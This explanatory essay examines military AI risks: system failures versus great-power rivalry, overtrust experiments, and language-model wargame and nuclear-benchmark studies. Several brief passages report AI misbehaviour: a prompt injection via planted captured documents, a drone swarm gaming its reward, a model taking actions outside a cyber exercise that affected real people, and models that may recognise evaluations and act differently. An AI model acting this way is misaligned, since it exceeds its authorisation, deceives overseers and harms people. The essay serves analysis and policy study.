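# Military AI: Risks from System Behaviour, Risks from Great-Power Rivalry, and How to Regulate Each

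## What are the two kinds of risk, and how are they told apart?

Military artificial intelligence is the use of AI by armed forces in weapons, intelligence, surveillance, planning, logistics, cyber operations and command. Most current systems rely on machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many armed forces already field such systems. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists among those in service the American Project Maven and the Israeli Lavender, which support command and targeting, and the Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and reportedly uses AI to find it.

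Such systems can do harm in two different ways. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how an unpredictable system could set off a conflict in a tense region. In their example, an armed robot is patrolling a disputed border when guards on the other side fire warning shots. The robot's software classifies the shots as an attack and returns fire, or recommends that its operators do. Neither government wanted a firefight, and the army that sent the robot meant only to protect its soldiers.

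Suppose a nuclear-armed state wants to know where a rival keeps its missiles. It flies drones over the areas where the rival's mobile launchers move, lays sensors in the straits that the rival's submarines pass through, and uses AI to combine the results almost in real time, a possibility that *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes. Every system works as intended, but the rival's leaders come to suspect that their missiles are no longer hidden, so in the next crisis they have a reason to fire them before they lose them.

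The robot is an example of system-behaviour risk, which is the risk that an AI system does something its makers or users did not intend because it makes an error, behaves unpredictably or pursues the wrong aim. The missile hunt is an example of strategic-use risk, which is the risk that AI raises the danger of conflict between rival states even when every system works as intended.

Other writers make nearly the same distinction in different terms. Puscas (2023), in *AI and International Security*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, separates the risks of AI technology from the risks of AI to global security. The technology group includes inherent flaws, cyberattacks on AI systems, and people's misjudgements of the machines they work with. The global-security group includes miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. In some cases, sorting risks by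 cause would give a different result. If a faulty AI intelligence report leads a government to misjudge its opponent, Puscas classes the case under global security because the harm occurs there, even though it began with an error. Diplomats have also recognised both sources of risk. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, a blueprint from a series of international summits, lists design flaws and biased data alongside the way AI applications interact with global and regional conflicts.

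Both kinds of risk extend well beyond weapons that fire by themselves. Autonomy is a system's capacity to carry out a task without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack a target in this way once someone has activated it. Such a weapon need not contain any AI. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems can qualify, though they generally run on simple rule-based software. The definition that the United States has submitted to the UN is similarly broad, and critics complain that it could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

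A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that analyses information or proposes options while a person formally decides. In practice, people often defer to a flawed recommendation, especially when they are short of time. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found that this software raises issues which the international talks on autonomous weapons have left out or barely explored. The software can also contribute to a crisis when it has no role in firing a weapon. Kania (2017), in *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution*, gave the examples of a translation program that garbles crucial intelligence and an image-recognition algorithm that mistakenly flags a threat in a satellite picture.

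### Two test questions

Two questions help to sort any danger: whether it would remain if the system never erred, and whether it would remain if the states were not rivals. One answer does not settle the other, so there are four combinations.

| | Without rivalry, the danger would remain | Without rivalry, the danger would mostly go |
|---|---|---|
| **Without error, the danger would mostly go** | System-behaviour risk alone: an American air-defence battery shoots down an allied British jet | Error and rivalry together: a reconnaissance drone strays over a tense border and the neighbour takes it for an attack |
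| **Without error, the danger would remain** | Neither: a government turns autonomous weapons on its own people | Strategic-use risk alone: a state tracks its rival's hidden missiles, exactly as planned |

During the Iraq war in 2003, a Patriot missile battery misidentified a Royal Air Force Tornado as an incoming missile. Its American crew, acting on the machine's recommendation, fired in what they took to be self-defence and killed both airmen. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the RAF's inquiry blamed several factors, including the way the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing and the battery's autonomous operation. The war was with Iraq, and relations between Washington and London played no part in the deaths, so better relations between them would not have prevented the accident.

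The straying drone comes from a scenario in Puscas. A state sends the drone to watch movements near a contested frontier at a time of high tension. Engineers have trained its navigation software partly on simulated flights. Over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and villages, the vision system fails and the drone flies into the neighbour's airspace. Without the error, the drone would stay on its own side, and without the tension, the incident would probably end with an apology. With both present, the neighbour may read the flight as a provocation and shoot. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that others can interpret military systems' errors as deliberate acts.

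Such a reading leads to escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Escalation is inadvertent when a deliberate act crosses a line that whoever took it did not see. The drone's flight does not quite meet that definition, since nobody decided to send it across the border, but a neighbour who shoots at its control station in response might well cross such a line.

The questions have to be asked about one danger at a time, because a single system can pose several. The border robot could kill a guard simply because it misclassified shots, and this could happen even on a quiet frontier if someone fired warning shots at a smuggler's truck. For the killing to grow into a war, the two governments would also have to be in a quarrel. The guard's death therefore belongs in the top left of the table, and the war in the top right.

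Tracking a rival's missiles is dangerous even when the system makes no errors, because it can weaken the rival's second-strike capability, which is its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) explains that if both sides' weapons can survive an initial strike, the near-certainty of devastating retaliation deters each side from launching one. The result is strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that war can still happen under strategic stability, but only because somebody chooses it. Accurate tracking weakens this stability only between states that fear each other. If Britain learned to follow French submarines,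 France would object, but nobody would expect a nuclear exchange.

The two kinds of risk do not cover everything, as the remaining cell shows. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that machines that can replace soldiers threaten representative government unless safeguards prevent tyrannical use. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If a machine carries out that order, the harm requires neither a malfunction nor a foreign rival.

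These questions will not always have clear answers, and people disagree about whether the two kinds of risk can be separated in practice. They are useful as a first step because they sort risks by cause, which the more familiar terms for AI risk do not always do.

### Accident, misuse and structure

That vocabulary owes much to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). At the time, most analysts divided the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. Accident risk covered systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misinterprets its surroundings and crashes. Misuse risk covered people who use AI unethically, especially with malice; one fear was that a drone with target recognition could serve as a mobile home-made bomb. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that this division left out AI's destabilising effects on nuclear deterrence, which require neither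 a malfunction nor a malicious user. They added a third, structural perspective, which looks at how technology shapes people's environment and incentives, and how that environment in turn shapes the technology.

Their example was the European railway system of 1914. General staffs had drawn up interlocking timetables to move armies by rail, and these forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On one prominent reading, this contributed to the war's outbreak and scope, although many of the decisions were defensive and made by governments uncertain what the others would do. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the example holds either way, because the railways worked as their builders intended and nobody misused them.

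The mobilisations of 1914 also show the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own defence make another feel threatened and respond in kind. Governments that mobilised because they feared an attack appeared to their neighbours to be preparing one. AI could worsen this problem if it makes defensive and offensive preparations harder to tell apart. Whether it will is one of the questions Zwetsloot and Dafoe want analysts to ask.

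They object that the older categories, accident and misuse, tend to focus attention on only the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then concentrates on the same step. They cite the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars when the company was reportedly considering cutting the whole unit. Better vision software would not have removed those pressures on the engineers.

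Structural risk is risk that arises from the incentives and environment actors face, so changing one actor's conduct would barely reduce it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

Strategic-use risk overlaps heavily, but only partly, with structural risk. The missile hunt is structural in their sense, since replacing either leader with a more cautious one would leave both sides under much the same pressure. But some structural risks, such as monopoly or the loss of privacy, have nothing to do with war, and the Uber crash was an accident that also had structural causes. More importantly, strategic-use risk includes choices that governments make freely. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, written for a dialogue between American and Chinese experts, traces an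 AI-powered military crisis either to a technical failure or to a government's decision to use AI in a provocative or dangerous way, knowingly or not. The 2024 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues gives a motive for such decisions: when machines replace soldiers, fewer of a country's own people die, so its government faces less political pressure to avoid fighting, and limited clashes between major powers become easier to start.

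A leader who starts such a clash is a single actor who could have prevented it by choosing differently, so the structural label does not fit well. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) defines misuse as using a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would find undesirable. By that definition, misuse does not fit well either, because an army that attacks with a weapon built for attacking is using it as its makers intended.

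In the same work, Boulanin and colleagues describe the three-way division as still in frequent use, but they count harm from technology "working as it should" as an accidental risk. Their example is the internal combustion engine, which worked so well that it became ubiquitous and warmed the planet. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would presumably call that a structural risk. The phrase "AI accident" in a policy paper therefore does not necessarily mean that anything malfunctioned.

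### Why the difference matters for regulation

Suppose a treaty required every military AI system to pass demanding tests in the conditions where it will operate. The border robot might fail, and its makers would have to fix or withdraw it. The missile tracker would pass, and the tests could even make matters worse, because a rival has more to fear from a tracker proven to be accurate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued in 2024 that the same is true of autonomous weapons that make war easier to wage. They said the threat to stability grows as the weapons improve, even if fewer civilians die, and that better machine learning cannot remove it.

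Rules on human control have a similar limit. They require that a person can understand, authorise and stop a system's use of force, though instruments differ on how much control is enough. Humanitarian campaigners call for "meaningful human control". American policy calls for appropriate human judgment, and relies on testing, training and sound design more than on a person's direct control over each use of force. Either standard offers some protection against a robot that returns fire by mistake, but little in the missile case, where the leader who orders a first strike is already human, has full authority and may be acting on accurate information.

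Conversely, measures aimed at rivalry do not address failures in the systems themselves. An agreement to keep sensors away from each other's submarines might make relations between two nuclear powers more stable, but no such agreement would have saved the Tornado's crew. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats war arising from an AI race as a second-order effect, to be addressed more by managing relations between states than by changing how AI is developed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines safeguards built into computing hardware, acknowledges that an agreement could fully solve the problem of AI escaping human control and still leave states afraid of how a rival's progress would affect the balance of power. Those states would want a separate assurance, for instance that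 the rival's AI programme will not undermine their nuclear deterrent.

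## What can go wrong because of how a military AI system behaves?

A machine-learning system can fail even when every part is working, because the patterns it learned in training may not hold on a battlefield and it continues to apply them. Such a failure can be harder to trace than a jam in a rifle, where an armourer can usually find the fault.

This happens most simply through distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and then misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A human gunner would still recognise a tank on sand, but the model may have relied partly on foliage or shadow. Engineers call such systems brittle because their performance can drop quickly over differences that people would expect not to matter. More varied training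 data only partly solves the problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also describe a case in which developers train a weapon on many kinds of terrain but test it only in temperate Europe. As they tune it to do well in those tests, it can get worse in the tropics, even though the training data included tropical terrain.

Some military tasks have hardly any real examples for an AI system to learn from. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that an algorithm for detecting a nuclear attack would have to learn from simulated attacks. Its makers could test it against more simulations but could not know how well any of them matched a real attack.

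Opacity makes all this harder to notice. A neural network, the kind of model behind most modern AI, turns inputs into outputs through a very large number of numerical settings, and nobody can reliably tell from those settings why it labelled a lorry as a missile launcher. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon that picks a target because of faulty sensors, with an operator who cannot override it in time. An operator who could see that the identification depended entirely on one bad sensor would have a better chance of stopping the weapon. Opacity also makes the failure harder to investigate afterwards, because there may be no readable rule to find and correct.

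A system can also get worse after it has passed its tests. This can happen because the war changes, for instance when an enemy starts moving ammunition in civilian vans, or because the software changes as it adapts to new data or its makers update it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that models that advise commanders may drift in ways their operators cannot detect. Staff who saw a planning tool perform well in the spring would have no particular reason to check it in the autumn.

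Enemies will try to cause such failures on purpose. They might hack an early-warning algorithm or feed it false signals. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that a third party could do the same, and might provoke two nuclear powers against each other. Enemies can also hide instructions in text that an AI system will read. For example, if an intelligence service uses a language model to summarise captured documents, the model may follow instructions hidden in a document the enemy planted.

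The same article also gives reasons to expect armed forces to be cautious. They want equipment that works, they test it strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI is already a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. This argument is most persuasive for nuclear early warning, where a single false alarm could be catastrophic, and less persuasive for cheap attack drones, which several armies already use in combat.

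### When operators trust the machine too much

A person who checks the machine's output could catch many of these errors. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko, which used no machine learning, reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, did not believe the warning and correctly reported a malfunction. An officer using one of Oko's successors might pass a false warning on because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

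Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured how readily people defer to an AI's opinion. They ran two experiments, with 135 and 423 participants, that simulated a drone mission. Each participant saw a series of eight images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it had carried. A robot gave its own opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The instructions included a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

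The robot gave random opinions, disagreeing with participants half the time whether they were right or wrong, and it had told them at the start that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Accuracy in those trials fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, worse than chance, in the second. Participants who were initially unsure were more likely to switch, as were those who thought the robot intelligent. A plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box swayed people almost as often as a talking humanoid did.

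These figures are weak evidence of how often a trained analyst would defer to a real targeting system. The participants were not a military sample, Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to resemble real target identification, and no army would knowingly buy a system that guesses. Participants also never learned whether they had been right, so they had no scores that might have revealed that the robot was guessing. However, soldiers often lack that feedback too, at least when they make the decision, and these participants mostly did not overrule the machine even though they had full authority to do so.

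*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in the military, found more resistance. Participants often doubted that a computer program could understand right and wrong, and none described following its advice blindly. But people may feel more entitled to an opinion on a moral question than on a blurred image. The study also relied on what participants wrote about their own reasoning, and people who defer too much may not notice that they do. Holbrook and colleagues instead counted how often people changed their answers.

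Too little trust is also dangerous, because an officer who has learned to ignore a system will ignore it even when it is right. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that users tend to overrate a new technology at first and may underrate it later, after it has improved. If so, automation bias should be worst in the early years of a system's use, when users also know least about its faults.

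### Aims nobody intended

A system can also read a situation correctly but pursue something its users did not want. Training rewards what developers can measure, which is often only a proxy for what they care about. For example, developers might train a drone swarm in simulation and award it points for each enemy radar it destroys. The swarm might learn to fly close to the border because this provokes the enemy into switching on more radars, giving it more targets. In deployment, this behaviour could cause a crisis that the commander wanted to avoid, even if the swarm's sensors and aim worked well.

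An AI model has already acted outside the bounds of a cyber exercise. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that affected real people and organisations.

It is uncertain how much danger this poses in today's most capable models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' unintended aims was low. They tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. If they are right, the reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

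Testing may not be conclusive either, because a military AI system that can recognise when it is being evaluated could behave well on the test range and differently in the field. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

### Autonomy and unpredictability

Few of these failures depend on autonomy, though debate about military AI often concentrates on it. A simple landmine is autonomous but predictable. Whoever lays it cannot know who will step on it, which is a grave problem in its own right, but they do know what the mine will do when somebody does. The Israeli Harpy, a weapon of the late 1980s that flies around until it finds a radar and then dives into it, is more sophisticated but also follows simple rules.

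By contrast, a language model that only advises a commander has no autonomy over the use of force, but it may answer the same question differently an hour later. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want the law to define AI weapons by such behaviour, and would include systems that only advise on lethal force. Whether a model's unpredictability causes harm depends on how people use its advice and on how unpredictable it is. Researchers have spent several years trying to measure that unpredictability.

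### Language models as advisers on war

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an officer at US European Command gives a model reports of Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack. To find out what a model might suggest in such a case, researchers first had models play wargames.

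In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight countries over 14 one-day turns. In each game, one model played all eight countries. Each turn it chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack, and a second model described the consequences. The researchers scored every action for escalation, from minus 2 for a step such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear strike. They ran ten games for each of five models in each of three starting situations: an invasion, a cyberattack, and one in which nothing had happened yet.

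All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation during the game. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. In some games the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no predictable pattern. Nuclear attacks were rare except by GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. In the neutral situation, they made up 7 per cent of GPT-4-Base's actions, about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's and none of GPT-4's. GPT-4-Base's stated reason for one attack included the words "We have it! Let's use it."

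Militaries are unlikely to use that version, though Rivera and colleagues cite evidence that people can fairly easily remove the later training from a finished model. They present their work as a proof of concept and acknowledge that the wording of the instructions probably affected the results. They also suggest, but did not test, that the models may have been aggressive because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, and the models probably learned from that literature.

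Elbaum and Panter followed up on the point about wording by replaying the neutral situation with a small model, Mistral-7B, and changing two things that any user could change. One was temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Lowering it from 1 to almost zero cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. The other was the prompt. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent.

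Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. They tested only one model, although they picked it because they expected it to be hard to restrain. Their result shows that careful users can make a model much less aggressive. It also shows how much depends on the user, since Elbaum and Panter added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. An officer in a hurry might leave those words out, or add others that make the model more aggressive.

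Unlike these two experiments, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) had human players. The researchers divided 214 national-security experts into 48 teams and gave them a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams first set the rules for using a new AI weapon. They then learned that it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and had to plan what to do next. In separate games, three OpenAI models simulated such teams.

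On about half of the 21 possible actions, the models did not differ significantly from the experts. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 actions and the more advanced GPT-4o matched them on only nine, so the more advanced model was not closer to human judgment. The simulated teams were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but two of the three models were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets.

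Some of the models' reactions were odd. The briefing included three priorities from the president, the last of which was to avoid escalating the crisis. Lamparth and colleagues compared games with and without these priorities and found that including them made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what they did.

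### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, and uses newer models and a simpler format. It tests eight models from American and Chinese developers with multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that also develops language-model tools for military command.

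Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Seventy-six are about how far a state should escalate in a crisis, and the rest are split equally among arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to seek nuclear weapons. The scenarios leave the countries blank, so the team could put different states into the same situation. They also added sentences that raised the stakes, which brought the total to 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

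In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. Of the models tested, ERNIE chose the nuclear options least often, in 8 per cent of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23 per cent. Both are Chinese. Nearly all of the nuclear choices were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Claude never chose it. Yet Gemini was also the most likely to choose not to escalate.

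A model's behaviour in a crisis poorly predicted its answers to other questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. When asked whether a state should seek its own nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99 per cent of the time.

The models' answers also varied when a prompt was repeated. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

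| Model | Same answer in all five runs | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

Some of this inconsistency may come from the test's set-up. Jensen and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 1, which allows considerable randomness, and shuffled the order of the options each time. The shuffling seems to have mattered little, because models picked each of the five positions about equally often. A lower temperature would probably make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily better. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended using nuclear weapons most often. At the test's settings, an officer who received a nuclear recommendation from DeepSeek would often have received a different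 recommendation by asking again.

The choice of country had a larger effect than the added sentences. With North Korea as the acting state, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers on average. Pakistan came next at 20 per cent, and the United States was lowest at about 10 per cent. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in nuclear policy rather than prejudice. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a sample of the models' explanations read by the researchers, a quarter of those for China mentioned its no-first-use policy.

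To test framing, the team added a statement that the state's survival was at stake and suggested a strategic nuclear strike. DeepSeek made nuclear choices more often by 8.3 percentage points, and GPT and GLM by about 4. The other five models showed no significant change. When the team suggested a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's choices shifted significantly.

Forced choice suits comparisons like these because every model picks from the same list. The researchers can vary one detail at a time and see how the answers change, and they can count disagreements without interpreting hundreds of thousands of essays. But the questions have no correct answers, so the test alone cannot show whether a rate of 23 per cent is too high or 8 per cent is about right. The format also cannot show what a model would have proposed if a nuclear threat had not been one of the listed options.

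The team checked this last point on a small scale by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. In all 14, they proposed conditional cooperation, which the original list did not allow. An apparent refusal to cooperate in the main test may therefore often have been closer to conditional agreement. Of the 40 alternatives that models proposed across all topics, only one had a nuclear element.

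A real consultation would also involve follow-up questions, classified documents and an opponent who reacts. Kenneth Payne's crisis simulation, in which models lead opposing states over many turns, comes closer to including such an opponent. The benchmark tested only particular versions of the eight models, using English prompts, and a military product built on one of them might behave differently.

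### Would people do better?

One objection is that human soldiers make mistakes too. In the overtrust experiments, participants working alone misidentified 28 per cent of targets in one study and 35 per cent in the other. Holbrook and colleagues note that official American reports acknowledge hundreds of civilian deaths from drone strikes, while independent estimates reach the low thousands, and they attribute part of the toll to human bias. If a machine made fewer errors, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths. The objection is sound within limits, because a list of ways AI can fail does not show that it fails more often than people do.

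To compare people and machines fairly, researchers would need to give both the same cases, information and time to decide. They would also have to test the two together, since that is how armies will mostly use these systems. A machine that beats the average analyst might still make a team worse if analysts defer to it in the cases where they know better. The cases would need to include unfamiliar terrain and an opponent who is trying to deceive, because testing the machine only under the conditions it was trained on would overstate its ability.

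A comparison of military AI systems with soldiers would have to record how errors cluster and how much harm each one does, as well as how many there are. Soldiers tend to make different mistakes at different times, and one may notice another's, but a thousand drones running the same software could all make the same mistake at once.

Nobody can mark advice on nuclear crises right or wrong, so the best available standard is the range of expert opinion. Lamparth and colleagues came closest to comparing models with experts in this way, but they used models that are now old and a game of only two moves. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with their results and recommend collecting some. They expect to need a wide range of people because experts can disagree starkly about the same scenario. Consistency would be harder to compare, because an expert who is asked the same question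 five times will remember their previous answers.

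## What can go wrong when the system works as intended?

Even if engineers fixed all these faults and military AI systems did only what their users wanted, four dangers would remain. A state could use AI to find a rival's hidden nuclear weapons. It could go to war more readily because fewer of its own soldiers would die. Fighting could become so fast that leaders had only minutes to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. And rival states could build up their forces because each feared the other's AI.

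### Finding the other side's missiles

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who work on technology and national security, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a state can undermine a rival's second-strike capability in three ways. It can destroy the rival's weapons before they launch, disable the networks that carry the launch order, or build defences that stop the missiles. AI might help with all three. Much of the worry is about finding and destroying the weapons, because many are protected mainly by being hard to find. For example, Russia and China move missiles around on large trucks, and Britain relies entirely on submarines.

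The number of missiles that survive an attack depends heavily on how accurately the attacker tracks their launchers. In a hypothetical example, a state has 100 mobile launchers, each with one missile, and its rival attacks them all at once. If the rival finds and destroys each launcher with probability 0.90, ten survive on average, which is enough to devastate ten cities. At 0.99, one survives on average. If each launcher's fate is independent of the others', the chance that none survives is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

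| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

In practice, the launchers' fates would not be independent. If the attacker's satellite link failed, many launchers would survive together. At the extreme, an attack with a 0.99 chance of success might destroy either all 100 launchers or none. One launcher would still survive on average, but the chance that none did would be 99 per cent. Correlated failures therefore make it more likely that the attack succeeds completely and more likely that it fails completely, and neither side could measure the correlation before a war.

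The pressure to strike first comes from what each side expects the other to do. If the owner of the launchers waits and the attack comes, it will have about one missile left, but if it fires first it can use all 100. Firing first would still bring terrible retaliation, so its leaders would consider it only if they thought an attack was almost certain. The rival knows that frightened leaders might fire for this reason. If it believes war is coming, it would much rather strike first and face one missile than wait and face 100. Each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid, even if neither wants a war and the tracking works perfectly.

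A state that doubts its missiles would survive can also take less drastic steps. The *Introduction* to a 2026 journal roundtable on emerging technologies and strategic stability lists several, including lowering the threshold for using nuclear weapons and putting more emphasis on striking the rival's nuclear forces first. It adds that an attacker might use conventional weapons against nuclear forces, gambling that the victim would hesitate to respond with nuclear weapons. Such an attack would be easier to contemplate than a nuclear one.

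Real tracking probably won't come close to 0.99. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that an attacker would have to follow every launcher at the same time, pass the locations to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a truck drives at 50 kilometres an hour for 20 minutes. It could be anywhere within about 17 kilometres of where a drone last saw it, a circle of roughly 870 square kilometres, although roads would reduce the area to search.

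Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the most plausible role for AI is to combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes. But covering the oceans might take millions of sensors, some of them in waters where the other side could sabotage them. A navy could also play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker as a decoy. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one submarine would gain very little. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

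These obstacles make a deliberate attack unlikely, because a leader would need to be almost certain of success. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply trust an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons. However, the defender also cannot be sure how well its rival's secret tracking system works, and may plan for the worst. A system that would fail in a war could therefore still push the defender into riskier nuclear policies.

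From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits, and the Cold War did not turn nuclear. That is somewhat reassuring, but Moscow had time to adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a sudden leap in AI could leave the other side no time to respond. Even then, batteries, sensors and undersea communications would probably improve more slowly than software.

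### When machines replace soldiers

In 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues described a danger from autonomous weapons that does not depend on nuclear weapons or superhuman AI. They assume that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than a conventional war would. They consider this optimistic and would prefer that nobody had developed such weapons, but they make the assumption to show that a serious problem would remain.

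One concern is that war carries less political risk for a government when machines do the fighting. Sparing soldiers is a reasonable aim, but if governments went to war more often, total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people.

A weak country invaded by a much stronger power's army of machines could not drive it out by inflicting casualties, because there would be few soldiers to kill. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that the weaker country would turn instead to terrorism, assassination and attacks on the invader's civilians. Between major powers, they expect more small clashes, any of which might grow into a larger war.

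They argue that all this gets worse as the weapons improve. An army with mediocre robots has to send soldiers along with them, so its government still has to worry about casualties. If the robots are excellent, the soldiers can stay home, which also leaves fewer people on the battlefield who can report a war crime or tell the public that the weapons are performing badly.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore mainly recommend that armies not send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful number of people on the battlefield alongside them. They also want governments to disclose what their weapons can do and to give independent monitors access to command centres. The requirement for soldiers would be hard to defend to their families, since part of its purpose is to ensure that a country that starts a war risks its own soldiers' lives. It would be even harder to impose on a country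 under invasion. Ukraine has relied heavily on drones to defend itself, and machines that let a country defend itself with fewer losses may discourage others from attacking it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say much less about this possibility than about how such weapons reduce an attacker's losses.

### Evidence from drones

Autonomous weapons are too new for there to be much evidence of how they affect governments' decisions to go to war. The nearest substitute is evidence from remotely piloted drones, which also keep a country's own people out of danger. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and an Air Force reservist, has studied how drones affect decisions to use force and to retaliate.

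*Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) reports a survey experiment in which 78 military officers at two US Air Force colleges said whether they would recommend attacking a factory where a rogue state was developing chemical weapons. All of them read that the mission had a moderate chance of success and a 50 per cent chance of coming under attack, but the type of force varied at random. With drones, 63 per cent would have launched the mission, compared with 31 per cent with crewed bombers and 8 per cent with ground troops. Each group had only about 26 officers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

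When 303 members of the American public answered the same question, the type of force made no significant difference. Lin-Greenberg then asked 1,609 adults whether they approved of such a mission, which is closer to the public's actual role, and this time also varied the chance of success.

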